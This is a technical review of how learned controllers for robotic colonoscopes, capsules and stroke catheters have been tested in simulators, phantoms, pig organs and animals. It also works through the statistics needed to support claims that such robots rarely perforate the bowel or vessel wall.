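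Gao and colleagues trained a PPO policy in one simulated colon and tested it in two others, one with more bends and one with the same shape but a different surface. The policy steers by a depth map that a network estimates from the camera image. They noticed that a scope aimed at the deepest visible point turns too early and hits the inside of a bend, so they divided the image into 20 levels of depth and aimed at the centre of the eighth. The scope advances at 1 mm per second, and only while that point is near the middle of the image.

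The reward has no term for touching the wall. Gao and colleagues measured contact afterwards, as part of a safety score:

$$S = 1 - \left(0.6\,\frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{steps}} + 0.4\,\frac{\text{length of the path}}{\text{length of the centreline}}\right)$$

Gao and colleagues' policy scored 0.94 in the colon with more bends, compared with 0.73 for HI-PPO and 0.59 for PPO with a contact limit. The 0.94 doesn't fit the printed formula, under which a scope loses about 0.4 points for travelling the length of the colon and so can't score much above 0.6. To score 0.94 without a collision, a scope would have to stop 15% of the way along, and one that never left the entrance would get a perfect score. Gao and colleagues may have counted only the excess length of the path and misprinted the formula.

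HI-PPO scored 0.73 here and 0.862 in the earlier study, but the two scores come from different formulas and cannot be compared. Researchers could avoid this confusion by reporting each run's collisions and peak force alongside any combined score.

Gao and colleagues have built a physical prototype but have not yet tested the controller on it. Their simulation also leaves out the grease inside a real bowel, which reflects light and may cause errors in the depth network's output.

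### Plastic training models

A controller can steer a colonoscope through a plastic colon without having been trained. The magnetic colonoscope that Huang and colleagues described in 2021 completed 25 of 30 runs through a realistic model used for teaching colonoscopy, without help from an operator. The runs took an average of 15 minutes 38 seconds.

The magnet pulling the scope moved in 5 cm steps, and force sensors showed whether the scope had followed. The software chose each step using a search method called LRTA*, which estimates the remaining distance from each neighbouring position, moves to the most promising one and corrects its estimates when the way is blocked. In a simulated map, LRTA* took 75 steps, compared with 200 and 768 for two simpler searches.

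An engineer can see why a search algorithm chose each step, which is impossible with a neural network. A learned controller should therefore do clearly better than 25 out of 30 on the same model before it replaces the search.

*In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* (Kume, Taira and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pushes, turns and bends an ordinary colonoscope. The robot learned from an expert who steered it through a colon training model. One network sets the direction based on the lumen or folds in the image, and another controls whether the colonoscope advances, stops or pulls back.

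Of 72 runs, the robot completed 62 on its own and 10 with help. The automatic runs took 2.9 minutes on average, about as long as trainees took and twice as long as the expert. Training and testing used the same model in the same simple arrangement, without large loops, so the result does not show how the robot would perform in a new anatomy.

Kume and colleagues also left out 15 runs in which lubricating gel had stuck to the lens. Counting those runs as failures lowers the automatic success rate from 86% to 71%. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether the networks can steer with a clear picture, but they are the most interesting runs for a safety claim because they would show what the robot does when it can't see.

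Unlike the simulated controllers, this robot has a hard limit of 20 N on the force it can use to push or pull the scope. That is below the peak forces that Huang and colleagues quote for conventional colonoscopy. However, the limit applies where the robot holds the tube, and the force at the tip depends on friction and loops in between.

### Organs taken from pigs

Excised organs have the weak texture and bright reflections that make camera images hard to interpret. In *ColoACT*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a controller entirely in such tissue. Their robot is 34 mm long and pulls itself through the colon on two soft treads, trailing a thin cable.

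The controller learned by imitation from 214 recordings of a person driving the robot through excised pig colons. Some recordings showed recovery from a bad position or a blocked view. The network receives the camera image, a depth estimate and a map that highlights the ridges of the colon's folds. It predicts the next 16 commands, about one second of movement, and the robot averages the overlapping predictions.

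Hu and colleagues then tested the controller in four pig colons that it had not trained on.

| Section of colon | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 48 | 85.4% |
| Curved | 40 | 72.5% |
| One 90-degree turn | 10 | 70% |
| Two sharp bends in a row | 10 | 60% |
| Three sharp bends in a row | 10 | 30% |

The success rate was much higher with the added depth and fold maps than with the camera picture alone, which gave 35.4% in straight sections and 25.0% in curved ones. The last row of the table is closest to a real examination, because a colonoscope has to get round several bends in one go.

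Hu and colleagues measured how smoothly the robot steered. Counting contacts would have been pointless because the robot has no force sensor and its treads have to grip the wall. Steering was more than ten times smoother than with a controller that predicted one command at a time. Smooth steering reduces strain on the motors and steadies the camera image, but the robot can still press into a fold while steering smoothly.

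*Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning With Edge‐Contour‐Depth Fusion for Autonomous Wireless Capsule Endoscopy* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of reinforcement learning in an excised stomach. A magnet on a robot arm moves a camera capsule to view as much of the stomach lining as possible. The reward counts newly seen surface and progress towards a landmark, but has no term for contact or force.

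Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO policy in one simulated stomach. It brought 96.7% of that stomach's lining into view, but only 58.5% on average in seven others. They then gave the policy the positions of two landmarks at opposite ends of the stomach and made it travel between them. This raised the average to 97.3% across all eight stomachs.

For the physical test, Wu and colleagues scanned one pig stomach, built a virtual copy, trained the policy in it and saved the best path. A separate controller then steered the real capsule along that path. In five scans, the camera found 53 of 60 markers (the paper gives an average of 87%). A scan took 140 seconds, compared with 298 seconds for a trained person using a joystick.

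This is a good result for planning ahead, but a weak test of the learned policy, which made no live decisions in the pig stomach. The policy had also trained on a copy of that stomach, so the experiment did not test it on new anatomy. Wu and colleagues ruled out live use because the policy tolerates less than 5% error in its inputs, and real magnetic tracking can drift by more than 7 mm.

### Recordings that missed a dangerous controller

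*EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test on recorded data can be. In the study, a motorised endoscope had to line up with an opening and move into it. An AI coding program designed the controllers and revised them after each round of physical tests, which people had to authorise.

One early controller combined two skills learned from recordings, steering towards a target and moving forward. It moved the endoscope forward after predicting only slight bending four times in a row. This rule looked sensible on the recordings because it allowed forward movement more often when the endoscope was well aligned. On the physical robot, all 16 runs ended in an emergency stop. The endoscope lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds, and did not respond to contact. This failure could not have shown up in the recordings because nobody had driven the endoscope that way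 while making them.

Ng and colleagues then replaced the design with a single network and limited how quickly the forward command could rise. Four successive versions succeeded in 2, 8, 14 and 17 of 21 runs. The third and fourth versions were also trained on failed runs, from which they learned to stop advancing but keep steering in situations where an earlier version had been about to fail. The first version needed five emergency stops and the other three needed none. Ng and colleagues also changed the instructions and the motor settings between versions, so they can't attribute the improvement to the failed runs alone.

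The final version succeeded in 16 of 21 runs in a second group of excised pig specimens and was better than every other automatic controller in the comparison. An experienced operator and a novice each succeeded in all 21 runs, so a hospital would have little reason to prefer the robot to even a novice.

### Learning from simulation or from demonstrations

Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning transfers poorly to real bowel because simulators can't reproduce how soft, sticky tissue responds to contact. Learning from recordings made in real tissue avoids this problem. Their controller transferred directly from one set of pig colons to another and operated autonomously throughout, while the capsule policy needed a virtual copy of the organ and a second controller.

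That supports their argument, but it is not a direct comparison because the robots, organs and definitions of success all differ. Hu and colleagues also did not try a simulation-trained policy on their own robot. Imitation doesn't guarantee transfer either. In the *EndoRSI* tests, a network of the type that ColoACT uses succeeded in 1 of 21 runs. ColoACT probably did better because its recordings came from the same robot and the same kind of tissue as its tests.

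Demonstrations also have a safety disadvantage. An engineer can train a policy under a force limit in a simulator, but not on recordings from a robot without force sensors, because they contain no force data. The policy can copy the operator's gentleness only as far as it is visible in the images. Developers could first train under a force limit in simulation and then adapt the policy with recordings from real tissue, but they would have to check that the adapted policy still respects the limit.

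None of the studies in the next table trained its own controller under a separate limit on contact or force.

| Study | Safeguard built into the robot | Safety measure in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Stops when it loses the view, then retreats | Collisions, force and closeness to the wall |
| Gao and colleagues | Advances only when the target point is near the middle of the picture | Collisions and path length |
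| Kume and colleagues | Limits on pushing force and bending torque | Average pushing force and torque |
| Hu and colleagues | Emergency-stop button | Smoothness of steering |
| Wu and colleagues | Restrictions on the robot arm's movements, manual takeover | None for contact or injury |
| Ng and colleagues | Limit on sudden forward movement, human emergency stop | Number of emergency stops |

Emergency stops are the easiest of these measures to interpret, because each one means a person judged the robot dangerous. But they depend on that person's attention and on what the camera shows.

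### Living animals and patients

The strongest evidence from a living animal is in *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026), where a robot steered a bronchoscope through a pig's airways using only camera images. The robot reached all seven targets, and CT scans taken during the procedure showed that it ended up about as close to them as a senior and a junior expert did.

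The scans can't show whether the controller was equally gentle. Breathing and the metal in the instrument blurred them so much that the bronchoscope could appear to stick out through the airway wall, so they are of little use for ruling out perforation. Airways also differ from the colon in ways that help a controller, since cartilage holds the larger ones open and a scan before the procedure can provide a map.

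Reinforcement learning was tested in living bowel early, though in a primitive form. Huang and colleagues mention a screw-shaped colonoscope, published by Trovato and colleagues in 2010, that adjusted its movement by reinforcement learning and was tested both in the laboratory and in vivo. It moved at 11 mm per minute in straight sections, so a metre would have taken about an hour and a half. Later learned controllers have mostly been tested in simulation.

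The capsule study's methods section describes an experiment in one live pig, but the main text reports no result from it. Magnetic steering that does not depend on a learned policy has advanced further in testing. According to Kume and colleagues, the Magnetic Flexible Endoscope, which an external magnetic arm can guide automatically, has been tested in live pigs but not in people.

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, also reports trials in pigs, in which a robot automatically moved the laparoscope, a rigid camera, while a surgeon removed a kidney. Keeping a camera pointed at the surgeon's work in an inflated abdomen requires far less contact with tissue than pushing a tube through the bowel, so these trials provide little evidence about the risk of perforation.

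The robots tested in people have not used a learned policy. *A UK single‐center pilot experience using a novel robotic inchworm colonoscopy system* describes a study from 2023 and 2024 in which an experienced endoscopist examined patients with the Endotics robot. The Aer-O-Scope inserted itself by inflating and deflating balloons in a fixed pattern. Kume and colleagues report that its maker withdrew it soon after it reached the market.

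Al Zaabi and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that nobody had evaluated reinforcement learning for colonoscopy robots in humans. Their literature search ended in 2024, but later publications suggest that the conclusion still holds. None of the newer colonoscopy studies described here involved a patient. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review from October 2026, still describes the evidence on robotic and semi-autonomous colonoscopy as mostly engineering work, preclinical tests, feasibility studies and small early patient series. A company may have run an unpublished trial.

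A cautious first step in people would be to let a doctor steer a robotic colonoscope while the learned controller calculates commands that the robot doesn't carry out. Developers could then check whether the controller misinterprets images of real human bowel without exposing anyone to its mistakes. But they would miss a controller that becomes dangerous only when its own movements determine which images it receives next. The lunging endoscope, for example, looked safe when its designers only compared its decisions with recordings.

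### Conditions missing from the tests

A patient's bowel is rarely as clean, still and healthy as the test models. The table lists five common conditions and the closest the studies have come to reproducing each one.

| Condition | Closest test | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid or gel on the lens | Hu and colleagues included blocked views in training. Kume and colleagues excluded runs with gel | The controller steers by a false picture |
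| Stool | None reported | It hides the lumen or looks like the wall |
| Polyps | Wu and colleagues fixed pieces of tissue to the stomach wall as artificial tumours, to test whether the camera saw them | The tip strikes a growth and makes it bleed |
| Bowel movement | Wu and colleagues varied the friction of the simulated stomach wall. The contact-aided stomach endoscope trained with moving walls | The lumen closes or shifts in front of the tip |
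| Diseased tissue | None reported | The wall tears at a lower force |

Disease can also mislead the steering. Many older people have diverticula, small pouches that bulge outward through the colon wall. The mouth of a pouch is dark and deep, much like the lumen, so a controller that aims for the most distant region in the image could steer into it. The pouch's thin wall is one of the weakest places in the bowel. The British pilot study sought patients with diverticular disease or earlier abdominal surgery because doctors expect their colons to be difficult. Developers need to test a learned controller on such anatomy in simulation long before using it in a patient.

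Several of these gaps would take little extra work to close. Researchers who already test robots in an excised pig colon can add fluid, smear the lens or attach artificial polyps, and record whether the robot stops, backs out or continues.

Testers can also check the colon directly for injury; neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report doing this. After each run, they could seal the ends of the colon, fill it with water under slight pressure and look for leaks, then examine the lining under a microscope for smaller tears. Repeating these tests on colons that an expert had steered through would separate damage caused by the controller from damage caused by the instrument.

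## Testing learned catheter controllers in blood vessels

Much of the recent research on learned catheter controllers concerns stroke and comes from one group at King's College London. The group tests its controllers on vessel shapes from patients' scans, including some not used in training. In two studies it also recorded how hard the wire pressed on the vessel wall. Few endoscope studies report this much detail, but all the group's force figures come from a simulator.

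### Removing a clot from a brain artery

In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the brain. In some patients, a doctor can pull the clot out through the blood vessels, a procedure called mechanical thrombectomy. *Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy* (Robertshaw, Karstensen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. The doctor enters an artery in the groin, pushes a guidewire up the aorta and into the carotid artery in the neck, and slides a guide catheter over it to serve as a stable base. The doctor then passes a much thinner wire and catheter through the guide catheter to the clot. To remove the clot, the doctor either pushes a folded mesh tube through it, lets the tube expand and pulls both out, or uses suction.

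Stopping early costs more here than in colonoscopy. An abandoned thrombectomy leaves the artery blocked, and treatment helps less the longer it is delayed.

Injury is also more dangerous in blood vessels than in colonoscopy. The review *What You Always Wanted to Know about Endovascular Therapy* reports perforation in 0.9% to 4.9% of patients. In *Insights into vessel perforations during thrombectomy*, 51.9% of 459 patients with a perforation had died by 90 days, and only 16.3% could live independently. Some would have died of the stroke anyway, but the death rate is more than twice the highest figure for perforations in colonoscopy.

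A guidewire perforates a vessel when its tip presses on one point harder than the wall can withstand. *Clinical expert consensus document on bailout algorithms for complications*, Japanese guidance on the heart's arteries, explains that the force is greatest when the tip meets the wall almost head-on, which makes winding vessels risky. Ignoring friction, a wire that meets the wall at 10 degrees presses into it with about a sixth of the force along its shaft, and one that meets it at 90 degrees presses with all of that force. Slippery and stiff wires also pass more of the push to the tip. In the brain, the risk rises when the wire or catheter crosses the clot, especially against resistance. The wire can also tear only the vessel's inner layer, which is called a dissection.

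The review advises leaving the device in place after a perforation because it may partly plug the hole, so automatic retreat can do harm here too. The force on the tip can fall either because the wire has slid free or because it has gone through the vessel wall, so a robot that monitors only force can't determine whether pulling back is safe.

### Adding tip force to the reward

The 2025 study by Robertshaw and colleagues simulated the second part of the route, from the carotid artery in the neck to the middle cerebral artery, where the clot usually is. The policy controlled both the thin wire and the thin catheter. It trained on vessels from ten patients and was tested on vessels from two others.

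The policy receives two-dimensional, X-ray-like coordinates for three points near the tip of each device at the current and previous time steps, along with the target's position and the policy's last action. The input does not include the vessel itself. The policy's network has a memory, so it can try one branch and switch to another if the tip is going the wrong way.

Robertshaw and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that encourages varied actions during training. They compared three basic rewards. One gave a point for reaching the target, rewarded progress along the vessel and subtracted 0.005 points per time step. Another came from inverse reinforcement learning, using demonstrations by a robotics engineer at a keyboard. The third combined the two. They then trained a second version of each with a penalty for tip force F in newtons:

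$$\text{penalty} = 0.01 \times \max(0,\; F - 0.85)$$

| Reward | Force penalty | Success, training anatomy | Success, held-out anatomies | Mean force, held-out anatomies | Mean time, held-out anatomies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | No | 100% | 93% | 0.29 N | 8.1 s |
| Progress | Yes | 97% | 78% | 0.24 N | 4.5 s |
| Demonstrations | No | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Demonstrations | Yes | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
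| Combined | No | 100% | 88% | 0.27 N | 13.6 s |
| Combined | Yes | 96% | 96% | 0.24 N | 7.0 s |

The training-anatomy column comes from a separate experiment, in which each policy trained and was tested on a single patient's vessels.

On the held-out anatomies, the penalty lowered the mean force with both rewards, and the highest mean was 0.29 N. It reduced the success rate by 15 percentage points with the progress reward but raised it by 8 with the combined one. The highest success rate, 96%, is not statistically distinguishable from the 93% for the progress reward without a penalty. Successful runs were faster with the penalty, perhaps because a tip that presses less gets caught less often.

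At 1.0 N, the upper bound on the reported forces, the force penalty is 0.0015 points per time step, less than a third of the penalty for the time step itself. A policy that pushes at 1.0 N for three steps to finish one step sooner still earns a higher total reward. The forces also varied widely, with a standard deviation (0.35 to 0.37 N) larger than the mean in every test on the held-out anatomies.

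The 96% may be too high as well. Robertshaw and colleagues evaluated each controller every 250,000 steps during ten million steps of training, and compared the versions with the highest success rates. If they used the held-out anatomies for all 40 evaluations, as the paper seems to describe, the highest rates are partly due to luck. A controller with a true success rate of 90% throughout would typically score about 96% in the best of 40 evaluations of 80 episodes each.

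### A controller that plans with a learned model

*Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (April 2026) covers the first part of the route, from the groin to the internal carotid artery. It compares SAC with TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. At every step, TD-MPC2 simulates many short sequences of actions in this model, estimates the reward for each and selects one of the best. It carries out only the first action in that sequence, then plans again.

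The reward depends on progress, time and arrival, but not on force. A hard push therefore lowers the reward only if it also slows the wire down. The researchers recorded the force at the guidewire's tip during the simulated tests as a measure of safety, but did not constrain it.

The researchers trained both controllers on ten patients' vessels. They divided the route into five tasks and ran each controller 50 times per task in simulation, on five held-out anatomies, and then five times per task in a phantom. The peak force in the table is the highest force in each simulated run, averaged over the runs.

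| Task | Simulated success, SAC | Simulated success, world model | Average peak force, SAC | Average peak force, world model | Phantom success, SAC | Phantom success, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groin to upper aorta | 94% | 94% | 0.35 N | 0.40 N | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Aorta to left common carotid | 8% | 38% | 0.66 N | 0.60 N | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Aorta to right common carotid | 8% | 52% | 0.54 N | 0.63 N | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
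| Left common to left internal carotid | 16% | 38% | 0.50 N | 0.54 N | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Right common to right internal carotid | 54% | 66% | 0.46 N | 0.57 N | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All tasks | 36% | 58% | 0.50 N | 0.55 N | 60% | 68% |

The world model was clearly better in simulation. In *World Model for AI Autonomous Navigation in Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Granados and Booth (2025) tested an earlier version on the same ten anatomies it was trained on, and it reached 65%, so the drop to 58% on new patients looks modest.

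However, the overall averages make the new patients look easier than they were, because the researchers used the same scan of the abdomen and chest for every patient, scaled to fit. The first task was therefore never really new. On the other four tasks, the world model succeeded in 48.5% of runs and SAC in 21.5%.

### The more successful controller pressed harder

The world model's mean tip force was 0.15 N, compared with 0.13 N for SAC, and its average peak force was 0.55 N, compared with 0.50 N. Both differences were statistically significant. The higher forces could be due to the world model getting further along the route and meeting more bends, except in the first task, where both controllers succeeded equally often and the world model's peaks were still higher. Its wire also moved more slowly in that task, averaging 24 mm per second compared with 41 for SAC, so limiting speed would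 not have been a substitute for limiting force.

The researchers describe all the recorded forces as well below 1.5 N, the rupture threshold they derived from a rabbit's vein. But 0.55 N is the average peak force, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.16 N. If the peaks were normally distributed, about one run in six exceeded 0.70 N, the average force at which a needle pierced facial arteries in another study. The highest of the 250 peaks was probably near 1 N. Neither limit applies directly to the guidewire in these tests, because it is about 0.9 mm wide, more than twice as wide as the needles used to derive both limits.

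The researchers argue that the small increase in force is acceptable given the large gain in success. They could be right, since failure leaves a stroke untreated. But they made this judgment after seeing the results and had not set a force limit before training.

A planner also makes such a limit easy to apply. The world model could learn from the simulator to predict tip force, and the controller could discard every action sequence whose predicted force is too high. The patient's protection would depend on how accurately the model predicts force, and the April study did not test this approach.

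### What the simulator leaves out

The simulated vessels in both studies have rigid walls and contain neither blood nor a clot. Robertshaw and colleagues justify the rigid walls in the two-device study on the grounds that the last stretch of the carotid artery is rigid and the start of the middle cerebral artery is fairly inflexible. This argument is weaker for the world-model study, which includes the aorta and the arteries of the neck. A soft wall gives way under the tip, which may lower the force, but it can also fold or stretch and hold the wire in place. The simulated forces could therefore be too high or too low.

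A simulation in which the vessel wall can't tear also can't measure the perforation rate. One of the most dangerous moments is when the wire crosses the clot, and a controller that reaches 96% of its targets in an artery without a clot has not been tested on that step.

Friction is another weak point, because the researchers adjusted it by hand until the simulated wire behaved like a real one on a test bench. Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, show that the resulting simulation can still be far from reality. They trained separate SAC controllers for the five tasks, used a fixed rule to switch between them, and tested the system on the same anatomy in simulation and in a printed phantom. The system got from the groin to the left common carotid in all 50 simulated runs but failed in all ten phantom runs.

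A specialist with ten years' experience as a consultant succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on the left side of that phantom and 10 of 10 on the right. The left carotid leaves the aorta at a sharp angle, and the catheter was straight, whereas in a patient a specialist would choose one with a bent or curved tip. The manoeuvre had looked easy in the simulator but was very difficult on the phantom. The researchers suspect that the simulated and real devices differed in friction and other properties, which also affect how hard the tip presses. Force figures from this kind of simulator therefore need checking on hardware before anyone relies on them.

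### A phantom built from a training anatomy

For the April study, the researchers printed a phantom in clear resin and tracked the wire with a hospital X-ray machine. The X-ray tracking is an advance over the February tests, which relied on an overhead camera's view through the phantom.

Both controllers succeeded more often in the phantom than in simulation, but the researchers had copied the phantom from one of the ten training anatomies, while the simulated tests used new patients. The success rates therefore don't measure how much performance the controllers lose on hardware. The comparison between the two controllers is also weak, since 68% and 60% are 17 and 15 successes in 25 runs each.

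Some of the failures would have been dangerous in a patient. In three runs, two with SAC and one with the world model, a device left the phantom where the aorta begins, which in a patient is the opening of the heart. The study counts these runs as failures to reach the target, but a safety reviewer should also count them as entries into a no-go zone. Five other runs failed because the wire went into the wrong branch, but the study doesn't report how often this happened in successful runs.

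The researchers did not measure force in the phantom, but they suggest estimating it from the motors' current in future work. That would show how hard the robot pushes from outside the body, not how hard the tip presses. Pressure sensors in the phantom's walls, like those in the specialists' tests described earlier, would measure contact directly at a few places.

### A phantom of a new patient

In *Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation*, Robertshaw, Boels and colleagues (August 2026) reported the first test in a phantom of a patient the controller had not trained on. They trained separate world-model controllers for each patient and task, then used the pooled experience to train a single controller for all tasks. Trained on 30 anatomies, this controller succeeded in 90% of simulated runs on ten held-out anatomies. The success rate in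 April was 58%, but both the training method and the number of patients had changed since then, so either could explain the gain.

In the new phantom, the average success rate was 60%. The researchers counted the left carotid twice, once for entering it and once for reaching the original target further up. Counting only April's five tasks, the rate is 68%, the same as in the phantom of a familiar patient. This is encouraging but rests on one phantom and five attempts per task. The controller never reached the original target in the left carotid, which it had reached in 60% of simulated runs.

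Robertshaw, Boels and colleagues also gave the controller extra training in a simulated copy of the new patient's vessels. A hospital could do this while an ambulance brings the patient from elsewhere. After 40,000 steps, or about 107 minutes, the success rate in simulation rose from 41% to 83% in one anatomy. In the phantom, it rose only from 60% to 67%, although failed runs ended closer to the target. The 107 minutes exclude the time to build the vessel model from the scan.

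Extra training for each patient also means repeating any verification, which would have to fit into the same wait before treatment. An engineer could run a fixed set of checks automatically and fall back on the original controller if the new one fails. The researchers make a more modest suggestion, that the specialist should keep full control if the controller can't complete the route in the simulated copy.

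The August study uses the same reward as the April one, which does not include force, and reports no force measurements. The group penalised force in its 2025 simulation, only recorded it in April and did not report it in August, while its controllers were moving from simulation to hardware.

### Compared with the endoscope tests

The catheter studies compare otherwise identical controllers trained with and without a force penalty, a comparison missing from the endoscopy evidence. An endoscope team could repeat it in simulation, preferably with a hard limit on peak force.

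The evidence on held-out patients is also broader for catheters than for endoscopes. The August catheter controller was trained on data from 30 patients and tested on ten more, whereas Wu and colleagues' first capsule policy was trained on one simulated stomach and covered much less of the lining in others. But several endoscope researchers have tested in excised pig organs, while the brain-artery controllers have been tested only in hard resin, which can't bleed, stretch or tear.

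A safety filter for catheters would also need different sensors from one for endoscopes. An endoscope's camera can show the wall ahead, but the catheter controllers receive only the positions of the devices and the target. The filter would have to match those positions to a scan to locate the vessel wall, and a flat X-ray image doesn't show depth.

### Animals and patients

As of August 2026, Robertshaw, Boels and colleagues knew of no test of autonomous navigation for thrombectomy in a living body. Earlier controllers of this kind had steered a guidewire through the veins of an excised pig liver, a useful test in real tissue but without a beating heart or brain arteries. *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* (July 2026) describes 20 bench-test runs in a silicone phantom kept at 36.8 °C by circulating fluid, which is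 closer to a patient than dry resin.

Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues think full autonomy is incompatible with current ethical, legal and regulatory rules. They expect the first clinical use to be shared control, in which a clinician makes the decisions and can stop the robot. In a hospital without a thrombectomy specialist, that clinician might be able to stop the robot but not finish the procedure.

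## How much testing a safety claim needs

None of the tests of learned endoscope and catheter controllers described so far covered enough patients to show that a robot perforates at most 1 in 1,000 of them. Many of those tests also used materials that can't tear. To make such a claim, a manufacturer needs more patients and evidence that the robot's measurements predict injury.

### No injuries in n runs

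Suppose a controller perforates the wall with the same probability p in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a perforation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At any higher rate, at least one perforation would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

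| Runs without a perforation | Upper limit, exact | Upper limit, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The run counts in the first two rows match the numbers of phantom and simulated runs per controller in the April catheter study. Some papers report a two-sided interval instead, which puts the upper limit after 25 clean runs at 13.7%.

A robot needs to be much safer than the 0.1% limit to have a good chance of completing a test of 3,000 runs without a perforation. If its true perforation rate is 0.08%, about the Czech rate for the colonoscopy itself, it will pass only 9% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it will pass 74% of the time. A trial would need roughly 140,000 examinations to have an 80% chance of showing that a true rate of 0.08% is below 0.1%. That is more than two years of preventive colonoscopies in the Czech Republic.

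### After the first perforation

A single perforation raises the number of runs needed by more than half.

| Perforations observed | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

A manufacturer can't simply extend the trial to the next row of this table after each perforation. A robot with a true perforation rate of exactly 0.1% passes the first test 5% of the time. If the manufacturer may extend the trial to 4,740 runs after one perforation, the chance of passing rises to 7.6%, and allowing a further extension to 6,300 runs raises it to 9.4%. The trial plan has to fix the number of runs in advance or apply stricter limits at each check of the results.

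Selective publication causes a similar problem. Al Zaabi and colleagues warn that many studies of AI for bowel-cancer screening leave out neutral or negative findings. Suppose 20 teams each test a controller that perforates in 5% of runs, and each team does 25 runs. About five or six teams will see no perforations, and if only those teams publish, the literature will report none.

### Repeated runs on one anatomy

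Running a simulator 3,000 times is easy, but those runs might be 300 repeats in each of ten colons. A controller that fails at a particular kind of bend will probably fail there repeatedly, but if none of the ten colons has such a bend, more repeats won't reveal the problem.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between runs on the same anatomy. At ρ = 0 the anatomy makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 each colon leads to perforation either every time or never. With m runs per colon and n runs in total, the number of independent runs they are worth is roughly

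$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation ρ | What 3,000 runs in ten colons are worth | Upper limit after no perforations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 runs | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 752 runs | 0.40% |
| 0.05 | 188 runs | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 runs | 26% |

Even a small correlation invalidates the claim, and ρ can't be estimated from a test without perforations because there are no failures to check for clustering within a colon. Counting patients instead of runs is more cautious. The 250 simulated runs in the April catheter study came from five new patients, so in the worst case the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%, not 1.2%.

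Testing also has to include patients with difficult colons. If the controller can't handle 1 colon in 50, a random sample of ten will include no such colon 82% of the time. Developers can deliberately oversample difficult colons, then weight the results by how common each type is among patients.

### No perforations in hard resin

A clean record counts in a controller's favour only if a dangerous controller would have been less likely to achieve it. In Bayes' rule, the odds that a controller is dangerous change by the ratio

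$$\frac{P(\text{no perforation} \mid \text{dangerous controller})}{P(\text{no perforation} \mid \text{safe controller})}$$

A tip that would perforate an artery can't perforate hard resin, so a test in resin will show no perforations whether or not the robot would perforate an artery. The test therefore doesn't change the odds that the robot is safe, whether it has 25 runs or a million. The 3/n rule would still give a reassuring upper bound, but only on the rate of perforating resin.

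By comparison, if a dangerous controller would perforate an excised colon in 10% of runs, it would complete 25 runs without a perforation only 7% of the time. After 25 such runs, someone who had thought the controller equally likely to be dangerous or safe should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 7%, if a safe controller almost never perforates the colon.

Rigid phantoms are still useful for detecting some events, such as a wire entering the wrong branch or a force above the limit at a sensor in the wall. Developers could also add thin inserts that tear at a known force. The 3/n rule would apply to those tears, but their relevance to a patient would depend on how the insert compares with living tissue.

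### Connecting force to injury

A force limit protects patients only if the robot keeps to it and the tissue survives forces below it. If F is the peak tip force in an examination, then

$$P(\text{perforation}) \;\le\; P(F > f_{\max}) \;+\; P(\text{perforation and } F \le f_{\max})$$

Testing the robot can put an upper bound on the first term, but bounding the second requires tests of tissue. Splitting a total of 0.1% equally allows 0.05% for each. To be 95% confident of both bounds together, the manufacturer would need about 7,400 patients in whom the force never exceeded the limit, and about as many colons that survived forces up to that limit. Nobody will get 7,400 colon specimens, so the second bound has to rest on a model of how tissue strength varies.

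Suppose researchers press a blunt tip of the right size into 60 human colon specimens until each one tears, and the tearing force averages 10 N with a standard deviation of 2 N. Without further assumptions, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 4.9% of colons tear at a lower force than the weakest specimen did. To estimate the strength of the weakest colon in 2,000, they have to assume a shape for the distribution of tearing forces.

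| Assumed distribution | Force that tears the weakest 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Weibull, often used for the strength of materials | 2.9 N |
| Normal | 3.4 N |
| Lognormal | 5.1 N |

With only sixty specimens, a manufacturer can't reliably tell which of these curves is right for the weakest colons. If it uses the lognormal curve to set the limit at 5 N, but the normal curve is right, about 1 colon in 160 will tear below the limit. Testing the tissue most likely to tear, such as the caecum, diverticula and inflamed bowel, would help more than testing additional healthy specimens.

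Excised tissue has no blood flow and doesn't contract, so the next step is to test on living animals. Twenty pigs without a perforation would still leave an upper limit of 14% on the perforation rate, which is too high to support a safety claim. Animal tests are more useful for relating recorded force to lesser injuries. Bruises and shallow tears should be common enough to count, and a veterinary pathologist can grade them without knowing how hard the robot pressed. If bruising starts well below the force limit, the limit is too high. Because some bruising is normal in colonoscopy, an expert should steer the same instrument in a comparison group.

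### Stopping rules for a first human trial

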